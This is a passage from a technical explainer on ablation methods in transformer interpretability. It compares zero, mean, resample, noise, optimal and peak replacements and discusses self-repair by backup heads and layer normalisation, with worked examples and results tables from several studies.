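In the intact model, these neurons are always either both off or both on. After mean ablation, the first is off and the second is partly on. That combination never occurred in training, so the model was not trained to handle it. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and here the mean value causes it.

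The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about circuits, raises the same objection, that the mean may lie outside the range of plausible activations. It adds that this can raise or lower the score. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and replacing one module's activation with an unnatural mean happens to push the predictions up. The ablation will seem to hurt performance on inputs where the model usually predicts too high and to help where it usually predicts too low, though the module may be irrelevant in both cases. The appendix argues for inserting the component's activation from another input instead, which is at least a value that the component really takes.

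How well the mean works as a replacement depends on the computation that follows. Li and Janson show that if this computation is linear and the error is squared distance from the original output, no constant does better than the mean. They also point out that the mean can be an arbitrarily bad replacement when the computation is nonlinear. A transformer is nonlinear almost everywhere, so the justification for the mean holds only approximately. The approximation is best when the head's outputs cluster around their average and later components respond smoothly over that range.

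### When zero means "off"

Zero is a more natural ablation value for some components than for others. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative, which for many neurons is most of the time, so later layers often received that value during training. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function whose output can fall to about −0.17, but an inactive neuron's output is still close to zero.

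The case for zero ablation is stronger for learned features. Nearly all of them are at zero on any given token, so zeroing an active feature restores its usual state. A feature's mean over ordinary text is also close to zero, so the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. For example, a feature that is active on 1% of tokens with a strength of 5 has a mean of 0.05.

The difference between zero and mean ablation can matter a great deal over a narrow set of prompts. If a feature responds to Python code and every prompt contains Python, the feature's mean activation is its full strength, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged and the circuit need not include it. This is convenient unless the researcher wants to explain how the model recognises Python, in which case the circuit is incomplete.

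A neuron can carry information even when it is off. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 0 on false ones. Zeroing it on a true statement gives it the value that normally goes with false statements, a dose of −1 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, rather than just removing the information about whether the statement is true. That is the right experiment for testing whether the model depends on the neuron firing. For testing what happens without the information, a value of 1.5, halfway between the two, may be closer to neutral, although the neuron rarely takes that value.

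Attention heads have no comparable off state, because a head always outputs a weighted average of value vectors. A head comes closest to outputting nothing when it attends to a token whose value vector is tiny, as induction heads do with the first token when they find no match. Li and Janson therefore leave the first position unchanged when they zero a head. That position holds the same padding token in every prompt, so it has no information to delete, and they regard it as part of the architecture.

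Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the model learns to work without them. Li and Janson accept that zero properly signals "no information" if the model was trained with dropout on the component in question. But they add that dropout encourages the model to spread a computation over many components, which makes it harder to interpret. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that normally relies on module M2 but has learned from dropout to switch to M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 then has almost no effect, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that M2 is unimportant. If M2's average output happens to be zero, mean ablation fails in the same way.

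### Choosing the reference distribution

The average removes whatever varies across the reference distribution and preserves whatever stays constant. Researchers can use this to decide what a knockout takes away. To see how much control it gives them, split a head's output on one prompt into three parts:

h(x) = μ_text + (μ_task − μ_text) + δ(x)

The first part is the head's average over ordinary text. The second is the extra amount that it writes on prompts of this kind, and the third is specific to this prompt. Suppose that, measured along one direction, a head averages 3 on ordinary text and 10 on IOI prompts, and that it writes 12 on the prompt at hand. If later components read this number linearly, with a weight of 1, the results are:

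| Replacement | What it removes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 + 7 + 2 | 12 |
| Average over ordinary text | 7 + 2 | 9 |
| Average over IOI prompts | 2 | 2 |

The 7 might represent the fact that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to use zero ablation if their circuit should include the mechanism that determines that the output is a name, and mean ablation if they want to treat that as given. A third option is to use an average over ordinary text, which removes the information that a name comes next but keeps whatever general bias the head supplies, so it is less likely to break later components by accident.

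Wang and colleagues averaged activations over their prompts with three unrelated names because an average over IOI prompts would also have preserved the signal that a name repeats.

Replacing a head's output with its average over the three-name prompts does more than remove information. No name repeats in any of these prompts, so the average output of a head that detects repetition will indicate that nothing repeats, and later heads may respond to that. This is a sensible baseline for IOI, because a model that detects no repetition has no basis for favoring either name. In other tasks, the absence of a signal might itself favor a particular answer.

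They also computed a separate average for each head at each token position, within each template. The reason becomes clear when two templates are lined up:

| Position | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When | Then |
| 2 | Mary | , |
| 3 | and | Mary |
| 4 | John | and |
| 5 | went | John |

An average over both templates at position 4 would mix a head's output on a name with its output on "and". The result would fit neither, and inserting it would disturb the model's handling of grammar, which the team wanted to leave intact. Averaging within one template avoids this because the positions line up.

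Because the average now differs between templates, it gives later components information about which template the prompt came from, so the knockout is no longer total in Li and Janson's strict sense. This is harmless if the template has no bearing on the answer.

The size of the reference sample also matters. According to Miller and colleagues, the original test of the IOI circuit used averages over only about seven prompts per template. When they averaged over more prompts, the circuit recovered more of the full model's logit difference. A likely reason is that an average over seven prompts still contains a seventh of the head's output for each one, including traces of particular names, which can push the model towards a wrong answer. These traces fade as the sample grows.

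Li and Janson faced an extreme case of this problem when they computed a separate average at each position over 20,000 IOI prompts of different lengths. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average came from that prompt alone, so mean ablation would have replaced the prompt's activation with itself. They therefore pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards into a single average.

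### When no matched prompts exist

This works because IOI prompts follow templates. Park and colleagues studied models that solve competition mathematics with long chains of reasoning. The prompts in that setting differ in length, subject and stage of the argument, so there is no obvious set that matches in everything except the reasoning.

They tried mean ablation in a pilot test on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They compared five heads that their circuit analysis had linked to reasoning with five that it had linked to the model's state before reasoning training. Mean ablation of either group lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from about 60% to about 50%. Because this did not distinguish the groups, they used zero ablation in their main experiments, which they describe as testing what happens when a group of heads is completely off.

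A method that separates two groups more sharply isn't necessarily more accurate. Zero ablation might separate them only because one group has larger average outputs. Park and colleagues' results for the same small model show how hard such a test can be to interpret. When they zeroed a group of heads taken from a circuit for trivia questions, the model's score fell to zero on three mathematics benchmarks and on a fourth covering graduate-level science. Those heads may be essential to mathematics, or they may supply constants without which the model can't produce coherent text at all, and zero ablation can't distinguish the two. Park and colleagues are careful to treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

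### A model whose circuit is known

In a trained model, nobody can check which method has found the right circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used a tool called Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer without any training, so the algorithm is known in advance.

Their example outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x":

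| Character | y | x | z | x | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 |

The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP layer, but the program does not use the first head or the second MLP layer. The first MLP layer marks each "x", and the second layer's head averages the marks over the characters so far. To do so, the head relies on position codes in the input embedding to identify earlier positions.

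The disputed connection runs straight from the input to this head, which uses only the position codes from it. Position 3 has the same code whether the character there is "z" or "x", so replacing the connection's value with its value from another input of the same length does not change anything the head uses. Neither does replacing it with an average taken separately at each position, so the circuit does not need the connection under either method. Zero ablation removes the position codes, so the head can no longer tell which characters to count, and the circuit then needs the connection.

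Neither circuit is wrong. They differ in whether working out positions counts as part of the task, which the prompts alone do not determine. An earlier study missed this when it defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but used it to grade three automatic search methods that replaced activations with ones from other inputs. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement as the searches and made two of the searches test individual connections, after which all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

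### Which method to use

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| Could the model do without this head's output altogether? | zeros |
| Does the behaviour depend on something that differs between these prompts? | average over prompts that match in everything else |
| Which components make the model output a name at all? | average over ordinary text, or zeros |
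| Does the behaviour need this neuron or learned feature to be active? | zeros, if zero is its usual off state |

The first question comes up when someone wants to shrink a model. Even then, an engineer can use the mean instead of zeros by deleting a head and storing its average output as a fixed bias. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two approaches for cutting a model down to the parts that one task needs. With zeros, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can push relevant ones outside their normal range.

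Running both methods costs little more than running one, and the combination is often easier to interpret than either result alone:

| Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| large drop | large drop | The behaviour needs information that the head varies from prompt to prompt. |
| large drop | little change | The behaviour needs the head's constant output, or zeros disrupted later components. |
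| little change | large drop | The head's normal output on the test prompts is close to zero, and the average inserted a false signal. |
| little change | little change | The head is unimportant here, or other components compensate for it. |

The second row most often leads to a mistaken circuit. Replacing the head's output with its average over ordinary text can help to resolve this case. If this replacement also causes a large drop, the head probably writes something that is constant across the task's prompts but unusual elsewhere, such as the signal that a name comes next. The head then belongs in an account of why the model attempts the task. If the replacement does little harm, the head's contribution is probably a general bias, as with the head that always adds 100.

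## Other replacement values and how far the choice changes the result

Zero ablation and mean ablation each insert a fixed vector, regardless of the prompt. Researchers have also replaced a component's activation with its activation on a different prompt, its most common value, or a constant fitted to harm the model's performance as little as possible, and have added random noise to the activation. All of these methods aim to remove a component's information without disturbing anything else, but none fully succeeds.

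### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces h(x), a head's output on the current prompt, with h(x′), its output on another prompt x′. Its advantage over the mean is that h(x′) is always a value the head really produces.

The name covers two procedures. In random resampling, x′ is drawn at random from the reference distribution, so the replacement carries no information about the current prompt. In what Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation, x′ is a contrast prompt for x. They point out that this removes only part of the information, since the two prompts share most of their tokens. The overlap also makes the ablation less disruptive, because the replacement activation fits what the rest of the model has computed. But someone has to devise a suitable contrast for each new task, and many behaviours may not have one.

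The main weakness of resampling is that the borrowed activation comes from a prompt with its own answer. The invented head from earlier writes 12 when the right name is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John". On a "Mary" prompt, resampling from a "John" prompt inserts 8. The score then falls both because later components lose evidence for "Mary" and because they receive evidence for "John". If x′ is another "Mary" prompt, resampling inserts 12 again and changes nothing.

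Resampling several heads requires choosing whether their activations come from the same prompt or from different ones. With different prompts, later components may receive "Alice" from one head and "Bob" from another. Using the same prompt x′ for every head avoids this contradiction, but then all the heads point to the same wrong answer.

### Gaussian noise

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method that uses noise to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they added a random vector to the embedding of each token in "The Eiffel Tower". The noise in each coordinate had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. They then restored activations from a run without noise and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

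Adding noise to an embedding requires no contrast prompt, so it works on any text. However, the original embedding is still part of the sum, and the model may recover some of it. The sum is also unlike the embedding of any real token, so adding noise can disturb the model badly while removing only some of the information.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed fitting the constant. Their optimal ablation replaces the component's output with

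a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x | do(h = a)), M(x) ) ]

where L measures how far the altered model's output is from the intact model's, typically by KL divergence. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

Their argument for a* applies to any replacement, fixed or random, that is independent of the current prompt. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of the constants it might take. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so no such replacement does less damage than a*. All these replacements delete the same information about the prompt, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from the values they insert.

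Even a* may insert information, because every possible value might convey something about the prompt to later components. Fitting also takes a lot of compute. The best constants depend on which other components the researcher has ablated, so a search that tests thousands of candidate circuits can't refit them for each one.

A less obvious problem is that the constant is chosen for good performance on the task. It can raise the logits of names in general, although it can't indicate whether "Mary" or "John" is right. A head that raises the logits of names on every IOI prompt will therefore look unimportant, just as it does under mean ablation over the same prompts.

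### Peak ablation

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) suggested replacing an activation with its most common value. They studied the individual numbers in a head's weighted average of value vectors, before the output matrix is applied, and called them attention neurons. To find each neuron's most common value, they sorted its activations over a dataset into narrow bins and used the midpoint of the fullest bin.

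They reason that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving it away from this default adds noise to the residual stream. Most of the attention neurons they plotted had activations distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so peak, mean and zero ablation are nearly the same for them. A minority were not distributed this way. For example, if a neuron is at 0 on 70% of tokens and at 10 on the rest, its peak is 0 and its mean is 3.

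The method works poorly when a distribution has two peaks of similar height, and the researchers found such neurons. One peak might mean "singular" and the other "plural", and then the higher peak is no more neutral than the lower one. Choosing each number's peak separately can also produce a combination that the head never outputs.

### One head under every method

The relation between these methods is easiest to see in a linear case. Suppose a head writes a single number with mean μ and variance σ², the model's output changes one for one with that number, and we measure damage as the average squared change in the output. Replacing the number with a constant c then costs

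σ² + (μ − c)²

The σ² term is the mean squared change from deleting the information, and it is the same for every constant. The other term is the change added by using a constant other than the mean. Random resampling produces a mean squared change of 2σ², because the replacement varies as much as the original. Adding noise of variance s² to the head's output produces a mean squared change of s², whatever information the head carries.

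For the head that writes 12 or 8 equally often, μ is 10 and σ² is 4:

| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | 104 |
| Noise with three times the head's standard deviation | 36 |
| Another prompt's value, drawn at random | 8 |
| Peak (12 or 8, which are equally common) | 8 |
| Mean | 4 |
| Optimal constant | 4 |

The mean and the optimal constant coincide in this linear case, but they can differ in a transformer.

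### Comparisons from 2024

Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They also ranked the components by damage under each method and compared the rankings with the one from contrast prompts, where 1 means the same order:

| Replacement | Damage relative to the optimal constant (median component) | Rank correlation with contrast prompts |
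|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 9.0 times | 0.59 |
| Random resampling | 5.6 times | 0.83 |
| Average over contrast prompts | 3.2 times | 0.83 |
| Average over IOI prompts | 3.0 times | 0.83 |
| Contrast prompt | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.91 |

By this argument, about eight ninths of the damage from zeroing the median component comes from what the zeros insert, as does about two thirds of the damage from replacing it with its mean. The optimal constant had to do less damage than zeros, means or random resampling, because it is defined as the constant that does the least damage. The definition did not guarantee its close agreement with contrast prompts, so that agreement is better evidence for it, if one accepts contrast prompts as the standard. The low correlation for zeros matters most in practice, because a researcher who keeps the components with the largest effects would keep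 different ones when using zeros.

The choice of replacement value also affects results for whole circuits, including the score of the original IOI circuit. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuit with 1,000 connections under each method. The circuit found with optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the one found with contrast prompts, 62% less than the one found with mean ablation, and 88% less than the one found with random resampling.

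They also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant in place of noise. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise on the subject lowered this to 12.3% and the constant lowered it to 8.7%, so noise had left more information about the subject's identity. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

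The constant therefore separates the layers more clearly into a few important ones and many unimportant ones. Part of this separation may come from the fitting, which minimises the gap left after restoration and so favours large recoveries. The fitting can't easily explain the near-zero values in the middle layers, which are more convincing than the large recoveries.

Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models, in steps of 10%, and measured how often the top prediction was right. These are the accuracies for Mistral 7B, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa Large, an older model that fills in hidden words:

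| Replacement | Mistral, half ablated | Mistral, 90% ablated | RoBERTa, half ablated | RoBERTa, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 51.3% | 11.7% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.8% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Activations on random tokens | 26.1% | 7.4% | 24.8% | 7.6% |

The intact models scored 60.1% and 73.0%. Peak ablation did the least damage to Mistral, but only by a point or two, and it did the most damage of the three constants to RoBERTa once most of the neurons were ablated. In an image classifier, the three constants were indistinguishable when half the neurons were ablated.

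The poor results for resampling are weak evidence about how well it works in circuits research, where the borrowed activations come from prompts that closely resemble the original. In this experiment, they came from random tokens, random characters or text generated by another model. The experiment also ranks methods by how little they harm the model. That ranking is useful for shrinking a model, but a method that does little harm could still be bad at telling important neurons from unimportant ones.

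### A small advantage under three replacements

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a model uses different connections to copy common and rare words. The experiment used five models from Pythia, a family built for research, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model had to predict the sixth.

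An automatic search found separate circuits for words of different frequencies, which turned out to be largely interchangeable. To look for any remaining specialisation, the researchers began with the connections common to all the circuits and added those found for only one frequency band. If the added connections were specialised, accuracy should rise more on that band than on the others. The extra gain, in percentage points, was:

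| Model | Resampling | Zeros | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| 1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage is statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. It disappears under zero ablation, which the paper treats as a sign that resampling had produced it.

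The results support this only weakly. With zeros outside the circuit, the three larger models were right less than 0.4% of the time, which is too low for one band to do noticeably better than another. The 160M model best supports the paper's interpretation, since the added connections raised its accuracy by 12.7 points both on their own band and on the others. With means, the advantage in the three larger models is bigger than with resampling, and although it failed a significance test, that doesn't show that it is zero. When the researchers added a band of very rare words, the advantage with means was positive in all three repetitions for every model.

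A significant result with one replacement and a non-significant result with another may be two noisy measurements of the same effect. In the paper's second experiment, on singular and plural verbs, the 410M model had a significant advantage of 1.9 points with resampling and only 0.2 with zero ablation, but a direct test found no reliable difference between the two (p = 0.22).

The search used resampling to choose each circuit's connections. With resampling, the circuits averaged 42% accuracy in the smallest model and 88–96% in the others. Mean ablation lowered average accuracy to between 14% and 68%, depending on the model, and zero ablation lowered it to almost zero in the three larger models.

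### A reference set that hid the circuit

The choice of reference set can matter as much as the choice between a mean and a resampled value. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B labels sentences after seeing twelve examples with arbitrary labels. In one prompt, "foo" might mark pleasant events and "bar" unpleasant ones. The score was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other, so a score of 1 means the model gave the right label about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

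To test their circuit, they kept 67 attention heads and the late MLP layers at the final position and replaced the outputs of the other thousand or so heads there. Earlier positions ran normally. They first used averages over ordinary text, and later resampled from prompts with the same pair of labels, by which time they had added 12 heads to the circuit. Each cell gives the score for rare labels such as "zorp", then for "foo" and "bar":

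| Heads kept at the final position | Averages over ordinary text | Resampled from matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.13 / 0.55 | 1.14 / 0.55 |
| The circuit | −0.79 / −0.88 | 0.67 / 0.27 |
| A similar number of random heads | −0.83 / −0.79 | 0.16 / −0.10 |
| None | −0.82 / −0.81 | 0.19 / −0.14 |

When head outputs were replaced with their averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than random heads or no heads at all. A researcher who ran only that test, without the controls, would have concluded that the circuit was wrong. Gao and Gao found that these averages were about 2.5 times as far from the heads' actual outputs as averages over the task's own prompts were. They suggest that replacing a thousand heads this way pushes the final position into a state that the late layers have never received as input.

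The 12 extra heads explain part of the circuit's recovery in the right-hand column, but they don't affect the bottom row, where every head is replaced. In that row, changing only the replacement values moved the score for rare labels from −0.82 to 0.19. The 79-head circuit scored even higher, at 0.88 and 0.33, when the replacement values were averages over matched prompts.

Matching the prompts was harder than it sounds. Gao and Gao at first borrowed activations from the next prompt in the list, but the dataset stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels. For the prompt with the labels "foo" and "bar", the next prompt contained the same sentences with another pair of invented labels, so its answer was the same except for the label's name. The borrowed activations helped the model, and the 79 heads seemed to score 0.49 above the intact model. With activations from a properly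 matched prompt, they scored 0.28 below it. In another dataset, the next prompt had the labels swapped, so the same mistake inserted evidence for the wrong answer.

Gao and Gao also found that when the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", keeping only the circuit gave a score 0.5 to 0.9 lower with resampled activations than with averaged ones. The labels "foo" and "bar" showed no such gap. In resampling, half of the borrowed activations come from a prompt with the opposite answer. This lowers the score only if the replaced heads carry evidence about the answer, and many heads outside the circuit can promote a familiar word like "animal".

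Replacing values with those from another prompt can lower the score more than replacing them with zeros. The heads that look up labels attend to the first token of the prompt when there is nothing to copy. On prompts where no label repeats, zeroing the value vectors that other positions read from that token lowered the score by 0.34 to 0.50, depending on the number of layers. Using the first token's values from another prompt instead lowered it by 1.50.

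### Keeping heads and removing them

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that Llama models use to judge the sentiment of Indonesian text, then tested the same heads on Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau. Their replacement values were averages over a sample with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative examples, because natural sentences have no obvious contrast prompts. They repeated the tests with zeros as a check.

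For Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit had about 53 of the model's 672 heads. One test kept these heads and replaced all the others, and the other replaced only these heads. As controls, the researchers chose equally many heads with relevance scores near zero, or at random from outside the circuit. Averaged over the five languages, the results as percentages of the intact model's accuracy were:

| Heads | Accuracy kept, means | Accuracy kept, zeros | Accuracy lost on removal, means | Accuracy lost on removal, zeros |
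|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 91% | 64% | 30% | 16% |
| Relevance near zero | 62% | 70% | 6% | 6% |
| Random | 62% | 52% | 3% | −2% |

Removing the circuit's heads had a larger effect than removing any other selected set, under both replacements. When the researchers instead kept only the selected heads, the ranking of the sets depended on the replacement. With the outputs of all other heads set to zero, heads rated nearly irrelevant by the method preserved more accuracy than the circuit did.

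Nur'aini and colleagues give more weight to the removal test in this check, because zeroing other heads can also remove interference. That is reasonable, but the circuit was partly selected to do well under mean ablation, since the procedure that trimmed it to its final size used these same two tests with mean ablation to decide which heads to drop.

### Where the disagreements come from

Zero ablation removes a head's average output and mean ablation keeps it, so large constant terms in that output account for some of the disagreements between the two methods. This is probably why the Gemma-2-2B head gave opposite results, though one person's small experiment on a single layer can't show how common such cases are.

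The number of components ablated at once can turn a harmless constant into a serious problem. Suppose a researcher replaces k heads that vary independently, each with variance σ², and each replacement differs from that head's mean by d in the same direction. In the linear model, the total cost is

kσ² + k²d²

With σ = 1 and d = 0.5, overwriting one head produces an error of 1.25, and the misplaced constant accounts for a fifth of it. Overwriting a hundred heads produces an error of 100 + 2,500, and the constant accounts for 96%. This is close to the worst case, because real offsets point in different directions and partly cancel. Still, it fits the experiments on Llama and Qwen, in which the choice of replacement mattered most when researchers kept a small circuit and overwrote nearly everything else. The same problem affected the Pythia circuits, because testing them meant overwriting about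 70% to 97% of the model's connections.

Distance from normal activations matters too, and the averages over ordinary text in Gao and Gao's experiment are the clearest example. But staying within the normal range is not enough. Random resampling on IOI inserted only values that GPT-2 small's components produce on such prompts, yet relative to the optimal constant it did nearly twice as much damage as the mean. An ordinary activation can still be wrong for the current prompt. An average may do little harm even if it never occurs, because it may be close enough to all the usual values.

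### What to report

A paper should state which replacement values it used and where they came from. If it used an average, it should identify the prompts, give their number, and say whether each token position has its own average. If it used resampling, it should give the rule for pairing prompts, because Gao and Gao's error was in that rule.

Researchers need to restate the reference set whenever they test a circuit on a new task. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) found circuits for ten string operations, such as copying and reversing, and tested each circuit on the other operations. When they tested the copying circuit on reversal, they set the ablated neurons to their average values from copying. If the circuit fails this test, it may lack neurons that reversal needs, or the averages from copying may be wrong for reversal. Repeating the test with averages from reversal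 would help distinguish these explanations.

Researchers should also test the circuit with at least two replacements that preserve different things. If they found the circuit using matched contrast prompts, zeros or averages over ordinary text are useful as the second replacement. Each replacement needs its own controls, one keeping a random set of heads and one keeping no heads. If the circuit scores no better than the controls, either the circuit is wrong or the replacement has broken the model, and researchers can tell which only by trying a replacement that disrupts the model less.

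When two replacement values give different results, the paper should explain why. If the two values are zero and the mean μ, a researcher can also insert 0.25μ, 0.5μ and 0.75μ. A steady change in the score suggests that later components use the constant roughly linearly, while a sudden collapse suggests that one of them has stopped working. Ablating a tenth of the components, then half, then all will show whether the difference is there when few components are ablated or only appears when small offsets add up. A paper that claims the two replacements have different effects should test that difference directly.

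## Interpreting a knockout when other components compensate

GPT-2 small has three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output in the IOI task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Later heads then received a residual stream without the name movers' output, and some of them wrote the right name themselves. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, the small drop doesn't show that the name movers hardly matter.

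### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching after the knockout and picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, which they called backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first mention of the wrong name, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

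In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

Some of the eight backup heads may not be backups. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head's knockout effect changed after the name movers were removed. For three of the four heads that resemble name movers, it barely changed. These heads were probably included because Wang and colleagues chose heads whose direct effect was large after the knockout, whether or not it had grown. Other backups did respond. The contribution of head 2 in layer 10 to the logit difference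 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 2 in layer 11 rose from −0.36 to 0.24.

### Dropout as an explanation

Wang and colleagues conjectured that the cause was dropout, which trains a model to work without some of its activations. *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind paper, looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

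"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) found that a language model compensated when an attention layer was knocked out. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which the paper compared to the Hydra growing new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest for knockouts in the middle layers, where the two responses together offset about 70% of the resulting drop in that logit.

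Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may have encouraged it in GPT-2. The DeepMind team guessed that gradient descent occasionally breaks parts of a model during training, which would have an effect similar to dropout's, but they did not test this.

### Direct and total effects

Measuring compensation takes two numbers for each component:

direct effect = drop in the score if all later components keep their original outputs

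total effect = drop in the score if later components recompute

An ordinary knockout measures the total effect. The logit projection gives the direct effect if the replacement contributes nothing to the answer. In the Chinchilla model, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though a knockout can also disrupt later components, which could make the total effect larger.

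Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the right token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is knocked out. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and knocking it out lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. They measured this for single heads in several model families on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text, replacing each head's output with one from unrelated text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest.

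Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. An average such as "70% repaired" is therefore a poor guide to any one prompt.

The Chinchilla model's early layers showed the opposite pattern, a large total effect with almost no direct effect. Like a previous-token head, they supply information that later layers use.

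### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Part of self-repair needs no backup component at all. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Components that support the same answer tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive

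change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution, and the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm's rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though this figure is rough because they had to cap extreme values. How often the LayerNorm divisor shrinks also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled outputs, 99% with the mean output and 100% with zeros.

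Later studies found a smaller role for rescaling. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors at their original values, the IOI backups kept about 80% of their growth. In their true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. Some of the gap is probably because Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between answers. Increasing a logit difference of 3.56 by 2% adds only 0.07.

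### Components that stop suppressing an answer

Suppose one component adds 1 to the correct answer's logit, and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Knocking out the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The direct effect is 1 and the self-repair is 0.7, even though no other component adds to the logit in place of the first.

Rushing and Nanda found neurons that compensate when a head is ablated. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ between prompts, so they are hard to list in advance.

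In the IOI task, the two negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's logit, also compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced the name movers' input to these heads with activations from prompts with three unrelated names. The two heads then attended almost equally to both names instead of singling out the right one.

Changes in negative heads may account for more of the compensation than backup heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one negative head, head 7 of layer 10, normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25 but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are knocked out. That change of 1.52 is far larger than any they report for a backup head. However, according to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the negative head in GPT-2 medium lowers the wrong name's logit, which favors the right answer.

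Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general occurs when opposition already present in the intact model is released. In each of their four models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference between true and false. If a backup were switching on, its contribution should stay flat until these neurons' signal fell below some threshold, but the responses were nearly linear in the signal's strength. Of the 81 later units they measured, 68 responded reliably. As the signal weakened, 52 of these contributed more to the right answer and 16 contributed less.

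This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this task, but weaker evidence that every compensating component was opposing the answer beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a "counterweight" if its contribution rises as the signal falls, and that definition also covers a head that was already helping slightly and then helps more. They chose units that write words related to truth or falsity, so the 52-to-16 split may not hold elsewhere.

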